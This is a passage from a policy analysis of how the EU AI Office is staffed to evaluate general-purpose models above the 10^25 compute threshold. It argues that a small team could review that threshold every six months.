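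The work would also need staff. The Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If the number of models above 10^25 reaches 165 by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning projected, the same staff would have more than four models each. The AI Office employs over 125 people, but they have many other tasks.

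Some of those tasks are new. In a working paper from the Council of the European Union, the Commission estimated that it needed 53 more full-time-equivalent staff for the AI Office's additional supervisory role under the Omnibus, 15 of whom could come from other teams. Under the final law, the Commission should give the office adequate resources, but the funding still depends on the normal budget process. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

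Regulators who are short of staff should keep reviews simple rather than skip them. Two or three specialists could probably prepare a decision on the threshold every six months, using counts and estimates that researchers already publish. If they found that most models above 10^25 no longer needed close attention, raising the threshold would save the evaluation unit far more work than the review took.
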